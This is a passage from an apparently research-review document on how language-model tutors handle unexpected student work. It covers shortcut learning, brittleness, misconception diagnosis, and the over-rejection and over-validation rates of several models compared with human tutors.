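Without some assumption about how the training data relates to the data a program meets in use, the program can perform perfectly on the first and arbitrarily badly on the second. No training method can therefore make a tutor safe against every possible shift.

### Shortcuts

An AI tutor can also fail on new student work because it learned the wrong rules from its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions.

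An AI tutor that marks photographs of handwritten subtractions might learn to look for crossed-out digits instead of checking the arithmetic. This could happen if, in its training examples, correct solutions nearly always had crossed-out digits, because the children borrowed, and wrong ones usually didn't. If looking for crossed-out digits gave the right verdict 95 percent of the time, and checking the arithmetic only 90 percent because the program misread some of the handwriting, training that minimises errors would favour the crossed-out digits. In a school where nobody crosses out digits, the tutor would then mark every solution as wrong. If 80 percent of the solutions were correct, it would be right 20 percent of the time, while checking the arithmetic would still have been right 90 percent of the time.

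More examples from the same schools would only strengthen the shortcut. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes this point with a simplified model in which one feature determines the label everywhere, while another matches the label at a rate that varies from place to place. If that rate is the same throughout the training data, the data provides no evidence that the second feature is unreliable. A small number of examples from a school with a different method could help more than a much larger number from the original schools.

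Geirhos and colleagues note that psychologists and educators know similar problems in animals and people. The children who learned from two-digit examples to borrow from the leftmost column had also found a rule that fit every example they had seen. AI tutors have similar problems, such as treating a right answer as proof of right reasoning. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) reports that two classifiers trained to detect misconceptions caught fewer than 58 percent of those behind right answers.

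### Brittleness

Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes brittleness as a rapid decline or collapse in performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries. He adds that the people responsible for a system tend to misjudge those boundaries, and that most systems are more brittle than these people realise. A brittle tutor performs much worse just outside familiar conditions, usually without warning.

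Average scores can hide brittleness. For example, a tutor might judge 96 percent of familiar work correctly but only 40 percent of unfamiliar work. (A tutor that rejects everything it cannot recognise would score 40 percent on unfamiliar work if 60 percent of that work consisted of valid alternatives.) If 2 percent of the work in a test is unfamiliar, the tutor scores 0.98 × 96 + 0.02 × 40, or about 95 percent. In a school where 30 percent of the work is unfamiliar, the same tutor scores 0.7 × 96 + 0.3 × 40, or about 79 percent.

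A second tutor might be right on 93 percent of familiar work and 85 percent of unfamiliar work. It would score about 93 percent on the test, compared with 95 for the brittle tutor, but about 91 percent in the school, compared with 79. The two would be equally accurate if 6.25 percent of the work were unfamiliar. A buyer who knew only the test scores would choose the brittle tutor.

The second tutor is slightly less accurate on ordinary work but hardly brittle. A tutor that was right only 60 percent of the time on every kind of work would be inaccurate, and its developers would notice in the first test. Brittleness is harder to notice because a brittle tutor can still do well on ordinary work.

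Sensitivity to small changes is a separate fault from brittleness. A tutor has it if it accepts x = 3 but rejects 3 = x, or changes its verdict when a student rewords an explanation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this sensitivity in AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) by rewording their instructions without changing the meaning and dividing the new success rate by the old one. The paper also uses the word "brittleness" for agents that fail when a database returns its columns in a different order, so the terms overlap. But a brittle tutor can be consistent. It might reject 405 − 160 every time, however neatly the student writes it, and a test that only rewords familiar work would miss the problem.

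Some failures on unfamiliar work are not brittle, because the student or teacher knows that the program has failed to judge the work. This is the case when Andes asks what a student was trying to enter, or when DEBUGGY leaves a test without a diagnosis. Rabanser and colleagues treat this as a separate property, predictability, and ask whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models and two sets of tasks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their agents were not tutors, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more accurate tutor is less brittle.

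### Program repair before language models

Automated program repair had worked on large professional software, but in a 2017 experiment four leading tools together repaired 31 percent of beginners' faulty programs. Such tools take a faulty program and a set of tests, and look for a change that makes the program pass all of them. One of the four, Angelix, had reproduced the fix for Heartbleed, a notorious security flaw. In *A Feasibility Study of Using Automated Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments*, Yi, Ahmed and colleagues ran the tools on 661 faulty programs from an introductory course at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur. With 15 minutes allowed for each program, at least one tool found a repair for 208 of them.

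The student programs were hard to repair despite being short. Sixty percent of them failed more than half of their tests, whereas professional software in earlier repair studies typically failed only a few. The tools repaired 20 percent of these badly broken programs and 48 percent of the others. The tools also looked for small changes, sometimes to a single line, but 46 percent of the student programs needed changes in more than one place. Only one of the four tools had learned from past repairs, but all four were built on the assumption that the program was nearly right.

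The tools did worst on the earliest assignments in the study, which covered simple expressions and printing results. They repaired 3 of the 63 programs from those assignments, compared with 16 of the 33 programs that used matrices. One likely reason is that beginners often print the wrong text, and the tools were poor at changing text, so they could fail even on easy exercises.

Yi and colleagues then relaxed the goal to accept partial repairs, which had to fix at least one failing test without breaking any that passed. The tools could then offer a repair for about 60 percent of the programs. But when 263 students received repairs as hints, they took longer to solve their problems, while 37 teaching assistants graded better with them. The researchers suspect that the repairs fitted the particular tests too closely, and that experienced graders, unlike novices, could work around this.

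The original tools' performance dropped steeply, but their failures were mostly visible, since a tool that finds no repair offers none. Those results are also out of date. *Repairing Bugs in Python Assignments Using Large Language Models* (2022) describes a system that repaired 96.5 percent of 286 student programs from another introductory course in India, compared with 67 percent for a combination of older tools. The programs differ from those of 2017, so part of the gain over the earlier 31 percent may come from easier material.

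Software that repairs a student's program may not have understood the student's attempt. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, gave three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models faulty programs from programming competitions and told them to change as few lines as possible. The models tended to change more lines than the programmers had, and sometimes wrote a new solution. They also solved more problems when they started from scratch than when they had to repair an attempt, even one that was nearly correct. The programmers were not beginners, but a tutor that behaved this way would have trouble telling a student which line to reconsider.

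### Can a student error be unfamiliar to a language model?

One might argue that unfamiliar errors no longer exist for language models. Teachers' guides, research papers and online forums describe enormous numbers of student mistakes, and a model trained on most written text has learned to recognise them. Even if a student makes an error that nobody has described and that is new to the tutor's designers, its parts are still familiar, and the model can combine them to make sense of it.

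Descriptions of students' systematic errors in subtraction, known as "bugs", have been in print for over 40 years. *What Don't You Understand?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4, now several generations old, explained frequently chosen wrong answers from American national tests. Its explanations agreed well with those of experienced science teachers.

The step about combinations matters most, because no text could list them all. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalisation. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested this ability in image generators by training them on some combinations of visual skills and prompting them for others. The number of different combinations in training mattered more than the number of images. If the same holds for text, a model trained on the whole web has a large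 advantage over a classifier trained on one school's records, because its training data contains far more combinations.

Other experiments found narrower limits. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave openly available models examples of simple tasks and some of a task that combined them. The models often failed to identify which skills the combined task required. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on basic skills helped little with harder tasks that also needed an operation the training had left out.

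Researchers have not settled whether the errors students invent are recombinations of existing parts. Repair Theory was meant to generate all of these errors from a few parts, but it missed most of the bugs then known. A model may have far more parts to combine, but nobody has shown that it has enough to account for students' errors.

Success on unusual material can also come from having seen similar material before. Image models trained on web data seemed very good at recognising objects in drawings and other stylised pictures, while older models trained on photographs were not. Mayilvahanan (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) removed pictures in the test's style from the web training data and found that they explained a significant part of the performance. The reason for a tutor's success hardly matters to students who make common errors, but this result suggests that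 past success is a poor guide to how the tutor will handle an error absent from its training text.

The argument also covers only the student's work, the x in the definition. Even if every page of subtraction were familiar, the model's training data would not include which bug is common in this class or whether this teacher accepts 405 − 160. Someone has to supply that information, either upfront or in response to a question from the model.

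### Do models know which wrong answers tempt students?

If language models had learned what teachers know about mistakes, they should be able to predict common ones. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) provides data for testing this, with 1.7 million answers by 5,000 students to 3,395 problems on ASSISTments, an online platform for practising mathematics. Unlike earlier collections, it includes the text of the questions and the students' actual answers. One problem asks how many batches of spice mix a cook can make with 9 cups of chili powder if each batch takes ¾ of a cup. The correct answer is 12, but a student who multiplies 9 by 3 and ignores the denominator writes 27.

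Four openly available models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba were given 236 multiple-choice questions and had to name the wrong answer that students chose most often. They succeeded on 35.5 to 47.9 percent of the questions, compared with 35.8 percent expected from guessing. When asked for the least popular wrong answer, three of the four did worse than guessing.

In another test, the models saw a student's earlier answers and predicted the next one. On fill-in-the-blank questions, they predicted 39 to 50 percent of answers exactly, mostly by predicting correct answers. When the student's answer was wrong, they predicted it exactly only 3.7 to 13.5 percent of the time. Giving the models a longer record of the student's work did not noticeably improve their predictions of whether the student would answer correctly.

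Worden and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training text that mostly shows correct reasoning. That would weaken the claim that most written text contains most student errors in useful quantity. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found a similar gap using a different method, in which language models played students answering maths questions. The models' results predicted each question's difficulty for real students well, but their most popular wrong answer matched the real students' on only about 31 to 47 percent of questions.

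These results are compatible with GPT-4's good explanations, because explaining a wrong answer already on the page is easier than predicting which one a student will choose. A tutor mostly needs to explain, but prediction matters when an answer such as 355 has more than one possible cause and the tutor has to know which is more likely. The tests had 236 questions, so chance alone moves a score by about three percentage points, and the models received no examples or special training. The strongest models available by late 2026 were not tested and may well do better.

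### What a model needs in order to learn a misconception

The argument also assumes that a model learns the errors in its training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* by teaching misconceptions to three small models. They wrote a program that generates linear equations of 16 types and solves them either correctly or with one of about 20 known misconceptions, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that b(cx + d) becomes bcx + d. They first trained the models to solve at least 90 percent of the equations correctly, then trained them on faulty solutions. They counted a misconception as learned when a model gave the corresponding wrong answer at least 90 percent of the time on equations where the misconception applied.

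Models given only the wrong final answers reproduced the misconception less than 30 percent of the time, even after 1,600 examples, and for some misconceptions less than 1 percent. They also needed the intermediate steps, which show where the error enters, but school records usually contain only final answers.

With the steps included, a model trained on one misconception overgeneralized it and made mistakes on equations where it did not apply. Every new training example contained the error, so none showed where it didn't apply. Adding one correct solution for every four faulty ones largely solved the problem. Models that learned ten misconceptions together didn't have this difficulty, and their accuracy at solving equations correctly rose from 93 to 98 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the contrast between errors helped. But learning the ten together took at least 100 examples of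 each. With 80 examples of each, the models learned only one of the ten, and a single class is unlikely to supply even 80 examples of a rare misconception.

These thresholds do not apply directly to the large models behind commercial tutors, because those models learn from far more varied text, including plain-language explanations of errors. Reproducing a misconception is also a stricter test than recognising one. But the experiment does show that a model can fail to learn an error that is in its training data, depending on how and how often the error appears. A model may not learn a rare bug that appears only as a wrong number in an answer key.

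### What "out-of-distribution" can mean when the training data are secret

An out-of-distribution input is one that is unlike the inputs that are likely under the training distribution. Applying this definition requires knowing the training distribution, which the companies behind the leading models do not publish. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that outsiders can hardly guarantee that a model has never seen a given test question or a close copy. Copies spread quickly, and when one researcher excluded the websites that a well-known set of exam questions came from, contamination with those questions fell by only 1.5 percent.

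Researchers get around the problem in several ways, each of which gives the term a slightly different meaning. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes training a small model from scratch on simple stories without typing errors and then adding such errors to its input. The errors are certainly new to that model, but the model is far from being a tutor. *OODBench* (2026) measures how much a set of test images overlaps with the training data of open models, finds that the overlap is usually small, and infers that the images are unfamiliar to closed models too. That inference fails if a company has collected data that the open projects lack.

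A third way is to use unpublished questions. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models on a new set of physics questions before its release, so the models could not have memorised the answers. But for a tutor, whether the misconception is new matters more than whether the wording is, and an unpublished question may still probe a misconception that textbooks have described for decades.

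Schools can use a more practical definition, which counts work as out-of-distribution if it differs from the work on which someone has checked the tutor's verdicts. The tutor's maker can describe that work even when the underlying model is secret, and researchers can test the tutor across schools and years. A large model has probably learned from text about the children's method of adding ten to one number and one to the other, because the method is old and widely described. But if the maker tested the tutor only on American pupils who borrow, those children's work is still out-of-distribution in this sense, and nobody knows how the tutor will mark it.

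## How language-model tutors judge unexpected student work

Outsiders rarely know what a language model was trained on, so researchers test how it handles unexpected student work by giving it examples and checking its judgments. They have used valid alternative solutions, right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and wrong answers whose cause the model has to identify. Being good at mathematics helps a model less with these tasks than one might expect.

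### Solving a problem and judging an attempt at it

A model can solve 402 − 157 by any valid method, but to judge a student's attempt it has to follow the student's method and check whether each step is valid. Being able to solve the problem helps with judging, since a model that can find 245 can also identify 355 as wrong. However, when a student reaches 245 by faulty reasoning, the match with the correct answer makes the model more likely to accept that reasoning.

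Finding the cause of a mistake is even less like solving a problem. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya et al., 2026) gives the example of a student who answered 14 to 7². The human tutor recorded that the student confuses squaring with doubling, while a language model wrote that the student multiplies the base by the exponent. Both procedures give 14 for 7², but for 7³ doubling would give 14 and multiplying by the exponent would give 21.

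If w is the student's work and h is a procedure that might have produced it, the probability of the procedure given the work, P(h | w), is proportional to P(w | h) × P(h). A model that is good at mathematics can calculate P(w | h), which measures how well the procedure accounts for the work. Here P(w | h) is the same for both procedures. P(h) is how common each procedure is among such students, which a model can't work out from mathematical skill.

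Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-5 to solve 800 problems, and then to look for the first wrong step in a supplied solution to each. Both models judged solutions much more accurately on the problems they had solved correctly. This may be partly because some problems are easier both to solve and to check. In one exception, GPT-4 could not find 1/a + 1/b from a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42, but it confirmed every step of a correct solution.

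The study's absolute scores for finding errors look unreliably low. In one case, GPT-4 described the same error that the human annotators had marked but gave its step number as 3 instead of 2. The benchmark counts steps from zero, so it probably scored some correct diagnoses as failures.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) reports that five older OpenAI models solved 85.5 percent of 110 college algebra problems. The researchers then had people pose as students and ask the models for help. Reviewers rated the teaching as good in 90 percent of the conversations but found only 56.6 percent free of errors. Some of that gap arises because each reply is another chance for a mistake. If each of ten replies has a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, only 60 percent of conversations will be free of errors, and one wrong reply may be enough to confuse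 a student.

Skill at solving problems can make it harder for a model to judge student work. *MalruleLib*, in which Chen and colleagues turned misconceptions into programs, cites an earlier test on about 807 questions where models were substantially worse at identifying the reasoning behind wrong answers than behind right ones. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) describes a related problem in models that read photographs of students' handwritten work. When they misread the work of a student who had made a mistake, they sometimes reported what a correct solution would contain. This was especially common when the question assumed something not on the page. Such a guess is often right for ordinary work, because correct solutions resemble each other, but students can go wrong in many more ways.

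### Valid alternatives and wrong steps

To measure how a tutor treats valid alternatives, researchers need to know every valid step a student could take. For most school subjects, nobody can list them all. *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses propositional logic, where students prove a conclusion from given statements with a fixed set of rules. For example, one rule lets a student who has "if P then Q" and "P" write down "Q". With 15 rules and a few starting statements, a computer can work out everything that follows.

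The researchers took 516 partly finished proofs from the records of a logic tutor at a large American university. A language model played the student and wrote the next step, naming the rule and the earlier statements it had used. A program then classified the step as optimal if it brought the proof closer to its conclusion by the shortest route, as a valid alternative if it followed from the earlier statements but did not shorten the way to the conclusion, and otherwise as wrong. A true statement also counted as wrong if the model had justified it with the wrong rule or the wrong earlier statements.

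Next, a model acting as the tutor sorted the step into the same three categories and wrote two or three sentences of feedback. It did this with three levels of access to the solution. The "peer" received only the best next step. The "teacher" also received the rule and the statements behind that step, and the "judge" received all this plus the peer's feedback.

Yasir and colleagues scored the verdicts with F1, which combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of steps placed in a category that actually belong there. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either P or R is low. The seven models scored 94 to 99 percent on optimal steps, 0 to 76 percent on valid alternatives and 4 to 55 percent on wrong steps.

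The high scores on optimal steps are less impressive than they look, because every version of the tutor was given the best next step and only had to match the student's step to it. In the other categories, the tutor had to judge a step that did not match, and the models differed strikingly in how they did this.

| Model | Valid alternatives judged wrong (over-rejection) | Wrong steps judged valid (over-validation) |
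|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 54.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-o3 | 40.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.7% |
| Mistral Large | 26.3% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.8% | 70.6% |

Llama behaved much like the Algebra Cognitive Tutor, which rejects any work it cannot match, and Gemini behaved more like SQL-Tutor, which accepts any work that breaks no constraint. The designers of those older tutors chose whether to assume unexpected work was right or wrong, and they could explain their choice. A school that replaces one language model with another may reverse that assumption without being aware of it.

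The sum of the two error rates also measures how well a model could tell valid alternatives from wrong steps. A tutor that ignored the student's work and rejected a fixed share of unmatched steps at random would have rates totaling 100 percent. Llama's total was nearly 98, so it could barely tell the two apart. It had the highest F1 on wrong steps of all seven models, but only because it called nearly everything wrong. GPT-4.1 did best, with a total of about 67, followed by o3 with about 70. The other four totaled between 81 and 86.

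More access to the solution made almost no difference to scores. The choice of model accounted for over 95 percent of the variation, and the level of access for less than 1 percent. Yasir and colleagues infer that the limits lie in the models rather than in the information they received. The experiment does not establish this, because the extra information all concerned the same best step. None of the three versions listed the other valid steps, which a tutor would need to recognise an alternative by matching.

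The models rejected simple valid alternatives more often than complicated ones, so the difficulty of a step did not explain the errors either. They rejected valid alternatives most often when the student was close to finishing the proof.

The written feedback had similar faults. In one case, the student knew that the statement "G is false and B is true" was false, and wrongly concluded that G and B were both true, when both could be false. The peer praised the step. The judge, which had the peer's comment and the full solution, suggested that the student first try the rule used in the solution, but did not explain why the conclusion was invalid. Two annotators rated 100 pieces of feedback from each version and scored them lowest on identifying the error and giving the student something to do next. Having a second model check the first therefore helped less than one might hope.

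These figures have serious limits. The students were simulated, and the models appear to have graded their own work, since the study reports 10,836 pairs of steps and feedback (516 × 7 × 3) and there would have been 75,852 if each of the seven models had also graded the other six. A model that misapplies a rule as a student may well approve the same mistake as a tutor, so the rates of over-validation could be lower with real students. The models also faced different sets of steps, which makes comparisons between them less exact, and some of the scores rest on fewer than 50 steps. Gemini 1.5 Pro was several generations old when the study appeared, and even o3 and GPT-4.1 were not the latest. Llama and Gemini differ too much for sampling error to explain their opposite tendencies, but their successors may not share them.

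A tutor can accept a valid alternative, such as a longer proof, and still suggest a better one afterward. *MUSE* (2026) separates two decisions in tutoring on programming problems with several solutions. While the student is working, the tutor can support the student's approach or steer toward another. Once the student has a working solution, the tutor can introduce a better one.

### How tests made of mistakes hide over-rejection

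Many tests of language-model tutors contain only wrong student answers. A model that finds fault with everything does well on them.

*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five small open models could tell if a student's response contained a mistake, first from the response alone and then from the whole conversation. Adding the conversation improved every model's score on two collections of wrong responses, but lowered every score on a third collection, where three quarters of the responses were correct. It made the models more likely to call a response incorrect without making them better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. With the full conversation, they called 80 percent of responses incorrect, up from 56 percent, and the share of correct responses they recognised fell from 44 to 20 percent. One possible reason is that tutoring conversations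 are usually about mistakes, so seeing more of the conversation makes a model more likely to predict one.

The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small for a commercial tutor in 2026, but the weakness in the tests applies to models of any size. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) lists requirements for a good reply, including that the tutor not invent errors when the student's solution is correct. Only a test that includes correct solutions can check this.

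### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Some students solve (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and putting a minus sign in front of the result because the question has negative numbers. This gives −3, which is correct. The same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), but the correct answer is 3.

Imran and Bulathwela's *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* examined how often this happens and whether models notice. They used 20,964 responses to 15 questions on Eedi's mathematics platform, each with the student's explanation. Expert raters had found 343 responses, or 1.6 percent, that combined a correct answer with flawed reasoning. Two questions accounted for 71 percent of these, with 138 from the subtraction above and 107 from a question that asked for A in A/10 = 9/15. The question 2y = 24 produced almost none, because students who misunderstand the equation rarely arrive at 12.

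The particular numbers in the two troublesome questions caused the problem. Both questions test a procedure, but when the researchers removed them, the remaining procedural questions were no worse than the conceptual ones. A question writer who knows the common errors can work out what answer each would give and change the numbers if one of them gives the right answer. Even an incomplete error catalogue helps with this, though a writer relying on it could miss an unlisted error that happens to give the right answer.

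Imran and Bulathwela then tested models on 61 of the flawed but correct responses. T5-small, a small model they had trained further on Eedi's examples, detected 57 percent of them. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model with no such training, detected 84 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 69 percent for T5-small and from 72 to 91 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, but the difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance.

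The small model separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, which is probably why it missed some flawed explanations. An exploratory analysis found that the answer influenced the model's verdict more than the explanation did when the model missed a flawed explanation, and less when it caught one. Relying on the answer is a shortcut of the kind described earlier, and a reasonable one given the training data, in which a correct answer nearly always came with sound reasoning.

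A model can detect most flawed explanations and still misjudge many sound ones. Llama-3.3-70B detected 82 percent of the flawed explanations, almost as many as Gemini, but it also reported misconceptions in about a third of the sound ones, compared with 6 percent for Gemini. Letting Gemini reason for longer slightly lowered its overall accuracy.

Because correct answers with flawed reasoning are rare, even a 6 percent false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than detections. The researchers report about 4.3 false alarms for every genuine detection by Gemini, which is consistent with a 6 percent rate on all other responses, including wrong answers. In 10,000 responses, about 164 would have correct answers but flawed reasoning. Gemini would catch 137 of these and raise 590 false alarms among the other 9,836. But wrong answers are already marked as wrong, so a tutor would not need to screen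 them for this problem. If only the roughly 6,000 correct answers with sound reasoning could cause false alarms, there would be 360 false alarms, or about 2.6 per detection.

The ratio would be much better on a badly chosen question, where a known error gives the right answer. If one student in ten reached that answer by a flawed rule and six in ten by sound reasoning, Gemini would, at the same rates, correctly flag 84 students in a thousand and wrongly flag 36. A tutor could do better by looking closely at the few such questions than by treating every correct answer with suspicion. It can also ask the student to try (−5) − (−8), which takes a few seconds for a student who understands the method.

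The problem extends beyond short questions. Imran and Bulathwela gave Gemini 3 Flash other models' solutions to competition problems. Every solution contained a reasoning error. Gemini detected 93.5 percent of the errors when the final answer was wrong and 83 percent when the answer was right.

Language models that mark long solutions can also notice an error and still give too much credit. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a student who simplified a function incorrectly. The incorrect function happened to have the same minimum as the correct one, −1/2, on the interval in question. The model detected the mistake but gave credit for the later steps because they were consistent with the wrong function. Human markers judged that the mistake invalidated the rest of the proof, and the model's score was nine points too high.

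Another student wrote down part of an unexpected method that led to the correct value. The model praised this as an efficient alternative and gave almost full marks, although the student had omitted steps the marking scheme required. A model that accepts unfamiliar methods can therefore also give too much credit for incomplete work. A third student got the right area but skipped several justifications, and the model called the solution completely correct. Whether that is an error depends partly on the purpose of the exercise, since a tutor might reasonably accept the solution as practice but an examiner who asked for a proof could not.

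### Choosing a misconception from a list or describing it freely

When a student's answer is wrong, a tutor can pick the most likely misconception from a list, as older diagnostic programs did, or describe in its own words what the student seems to be doing. A list makes it easy to count errors and attach a prepared lesson to each, but new errors have to be put into existing categories. A free description can cover an unlisted error but is difficult to check, because two people can describe the same misconception in different words, or different misconceptions in nearly the same words.

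Mitton and colleagues compared the two approaches on 922 conversations between students and human tutors, who had labelled the students' misconceptions. The tutors used 546 different labels, most of them only once. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a conversation and all 546 labels and asked for the ten most likely, it did poorly. A simple program that counted shared keywords put the right label first more often.

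One method for matching a student's misconception to a list of labels has three stages. A language model first describes the misconception without seeing the list. A second program converts the description and every label into numbers that represent their meanings, then finds the labels closest to the description. A language model then ranks these labels. This worked better than giving a model the whole list at once, and a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters matched or outperformed Claude on several measures.

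The researchers had kept the misconceptions used for testing out of the training examples, so the result shows that a model can learn to describe misconceptions it was not trained on. However, the correct label was always on the list. If a student makes an error that has no label, the second stage will still return the nearest labels. A tutor that stores only the label then loses the record of what was unusual about the error, which the free description contains.

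The nearest label can be close in wording but mathematically wrong. In one case, the predicted misconception was that the gradient of a line is its horizontal change, but the student believed it is the point where the line crosses the vertical axis. Both misconceptions are about gradients, but they need different explanations. The chosen label can also differ from the official one while describing nearly the same error. The matching program preferred "believes the mean is the median" to the official label, which described a student who gives the median when asked for the mean, and it would be harsh to count that as a failed diagnosis.

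Free description helps less when the list is shorter. Lee and colleagues asked their five small models to choose among 55 algebra misconceptions. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was correct in 54.5 percent of cases when it chose directly from the list and in 51.8 percent when it used a version of the three-stage method. The weakest, Mistral-7B, improved from 8 to 26 percent with the staged version. Random guessing would be correct about 2 percent of the time. The three-stage method therefore seems worthwhile when the list is too long to compare all at once, or the model is too weak to do so.

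Mistral-7B was the best of the five models at detecting whether a response contained a mistake when it saw the response alone, but the worst at naming the misconception. This suggests that one score should not be used to represent both abilities.

### Slips mistaken for misconceptions

A tutor has to decide whether a student has a misconception before naming it. Ebling and Moores (2026) studied this in *Experiences in Reverse Engineering Student Mistakes Using Generative AI*, using an exam question from an operating systems course at the United States Military Academy. The question describes five programs, A to E, that share one processor. Students had to write down which program would run in each unit of time under each of four scheduling rules. The simplest rule runs the programs in order of arrival, and the hardest moves them between three queues with different time limits.

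The 89 students produced 120 incorrect solutions, 64 of them distinct. The two instructors diagnosed each distinct solution separately and then resolved their disagreements. On the hardest rule, their first explanations agreed only 58 percent of the time. They then gave the solutions, together with the correct answer, to ChatGPT 4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The instructors rated 63.5 percent of the models' explanations as useless or marginal, meaning that they accounted for less than half of the student's solution. Without Claude, which did especially badly on the hardest rule, the figure was 50 percent. When the instructors also excluded solutions that contained only slips, ChatGPT and Gemini gave good or great explanations 60 percent of the time.

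Slips caused trouble because the models attributed them to mistaken beliefs. If program A needs ten units of time and a student miscounts and writes only nine A's, every later program starts one unit early, and the answer is wrong in several places. When asked, without definitions, whether each error was random or systematic, the models classified all but one as systematic. In one case, ChatGPT's explanation was that a random error had become systematic because it affected the rest of the answer. Definitions and examples helped, but the models still did worse on slips than on systematic errors.

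A child who is told he misunderstands queues, when he actually lost count of the A's, may waste time on the wrong lesson. DEBUGGY could not have read a sentence about scheduling, but it was more cautious because it could attribute errors to slips or offer no diagnosis.

The language models also explained errors that only one student had made just as well as errors that several students shared, whereas a catalogue is weakest on rare errors. They did well on some of the cases that the instructors found hardest, too. When the instructors had at first disagreed about a systematic error, 10 of 12 explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini were good or great, compared with 19 of 36 when the instructors had agreed. The numbers are small, and Ebling and Moores express low confidence in this finding, but it suggests that a teacher who is stuck could use the models for ideas.

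All three models date from the first half of 2025, and they often failed to work out which programs were waiting in the queue. Current models follow such procedures much better, so that part of the result is probably out of date. The older models' tendency to find a reason for every mistake may last longer, because it does not come from an inability to calculate.

### Whether the reply depends on the diagnosis

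A correct diagnosis is of little use if it doesn't change the tutor's reply. Lee and colleagues tested this by telling their tutors the student's misconception, but deliberately giving them the wrong one in some conversations. After five exchanges, the student tried a new problem. The success rate was nearly the same whether the tutor had been given the right misconception or the wrong one.

GPT-5-mini, which can do algebra well, simulated the students in this experiment. A simulated student may recover from its assigned misconception after almost any sensible hint, so the test could miss a benefit that real students would get. Still, the result is similar to that of the 1989 comparison, in which reteaching the correct procedure worked about as well as addressing the student's particular error.

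In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) took 75 moments from sessions with Lynnette, a rule-based tutor for equations, and asked three models for advice on what to tell the student. They then removed one piece of information at a time, such as the student's incorrect steps, and measured whether the meaning of the advice changed more than it would by chance. Removing the incorrect steps significantly changed the advice of only one model, Llama3-70B. The stronger GPT-4o showed no clear effect.

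The study included 15 such comparisons, so one result at this level of significance would not be surprising even if no model had adapted. But a test with 75 situations can miss modest changes. The only possibility it rules out with any confidence is that the advice from these 2024 models depended heavily on the student's errors.

### How the models compare with human tutors

Human tutors also misread students, so judging the models fairly requires comparing them with people. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) analysed replies to students' errors in 296 conversations from elementary and middle-school mathematics. An expert tutor and seven language models had replied to each conversation, and a novice tutor had replied to 76 of them. Annotators had judged whether each reply identified the mistake, showed where it was,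 offered guidance and made clear what to do next.

Expert tutors scored well above novices. The larger models came close to the experts on average and clearly outperformed the novices, a strong result for models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B, which were already old when the paper appeared. The comparison with novices is relevant because many students who use an automated tutor would otherwise have a novice tutor or none. The experts' greatest advantage was in making the next step clear. They also asked students to explain their reasoning more often than the models did, which matters for unexpected work because a student's explanation can distinguish between two causes of the same answer.

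The task left out the hardest part of judging unfamiliar work, which is deciding whether the student has made a mistake, because the sample instructions told the model that there was one. In the example, the student answers 1,512 to 36 + 42, apparently having multiplied instead of adding. Such a test could not include a valid alternative method or a correct answer with faulty reasoning. One reply in the collection shows how expecting a mistake might affect a model's judgment. The model said there might be a small mistake in the student's last step, then concluded that the calculation and the final answer were both correct.

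Newer models are better at noticing mistakes, but locating them is still harder. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V4 Flash on conversations from the same source. The models identified that there was a mistake in 91.5 to 100 percent of cases and showed where it was in 72.5 to 78 percent. Between 46.5 and 63.5 percent of their replies made clear what the student should do next. An automated judge gave these scores. Lee and colleagues describe the conversations in this collection as containing only wrong answers, so a model that always announced a mistake would get full marks for noticing mistakes, though it would be harder to score well on location that way. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

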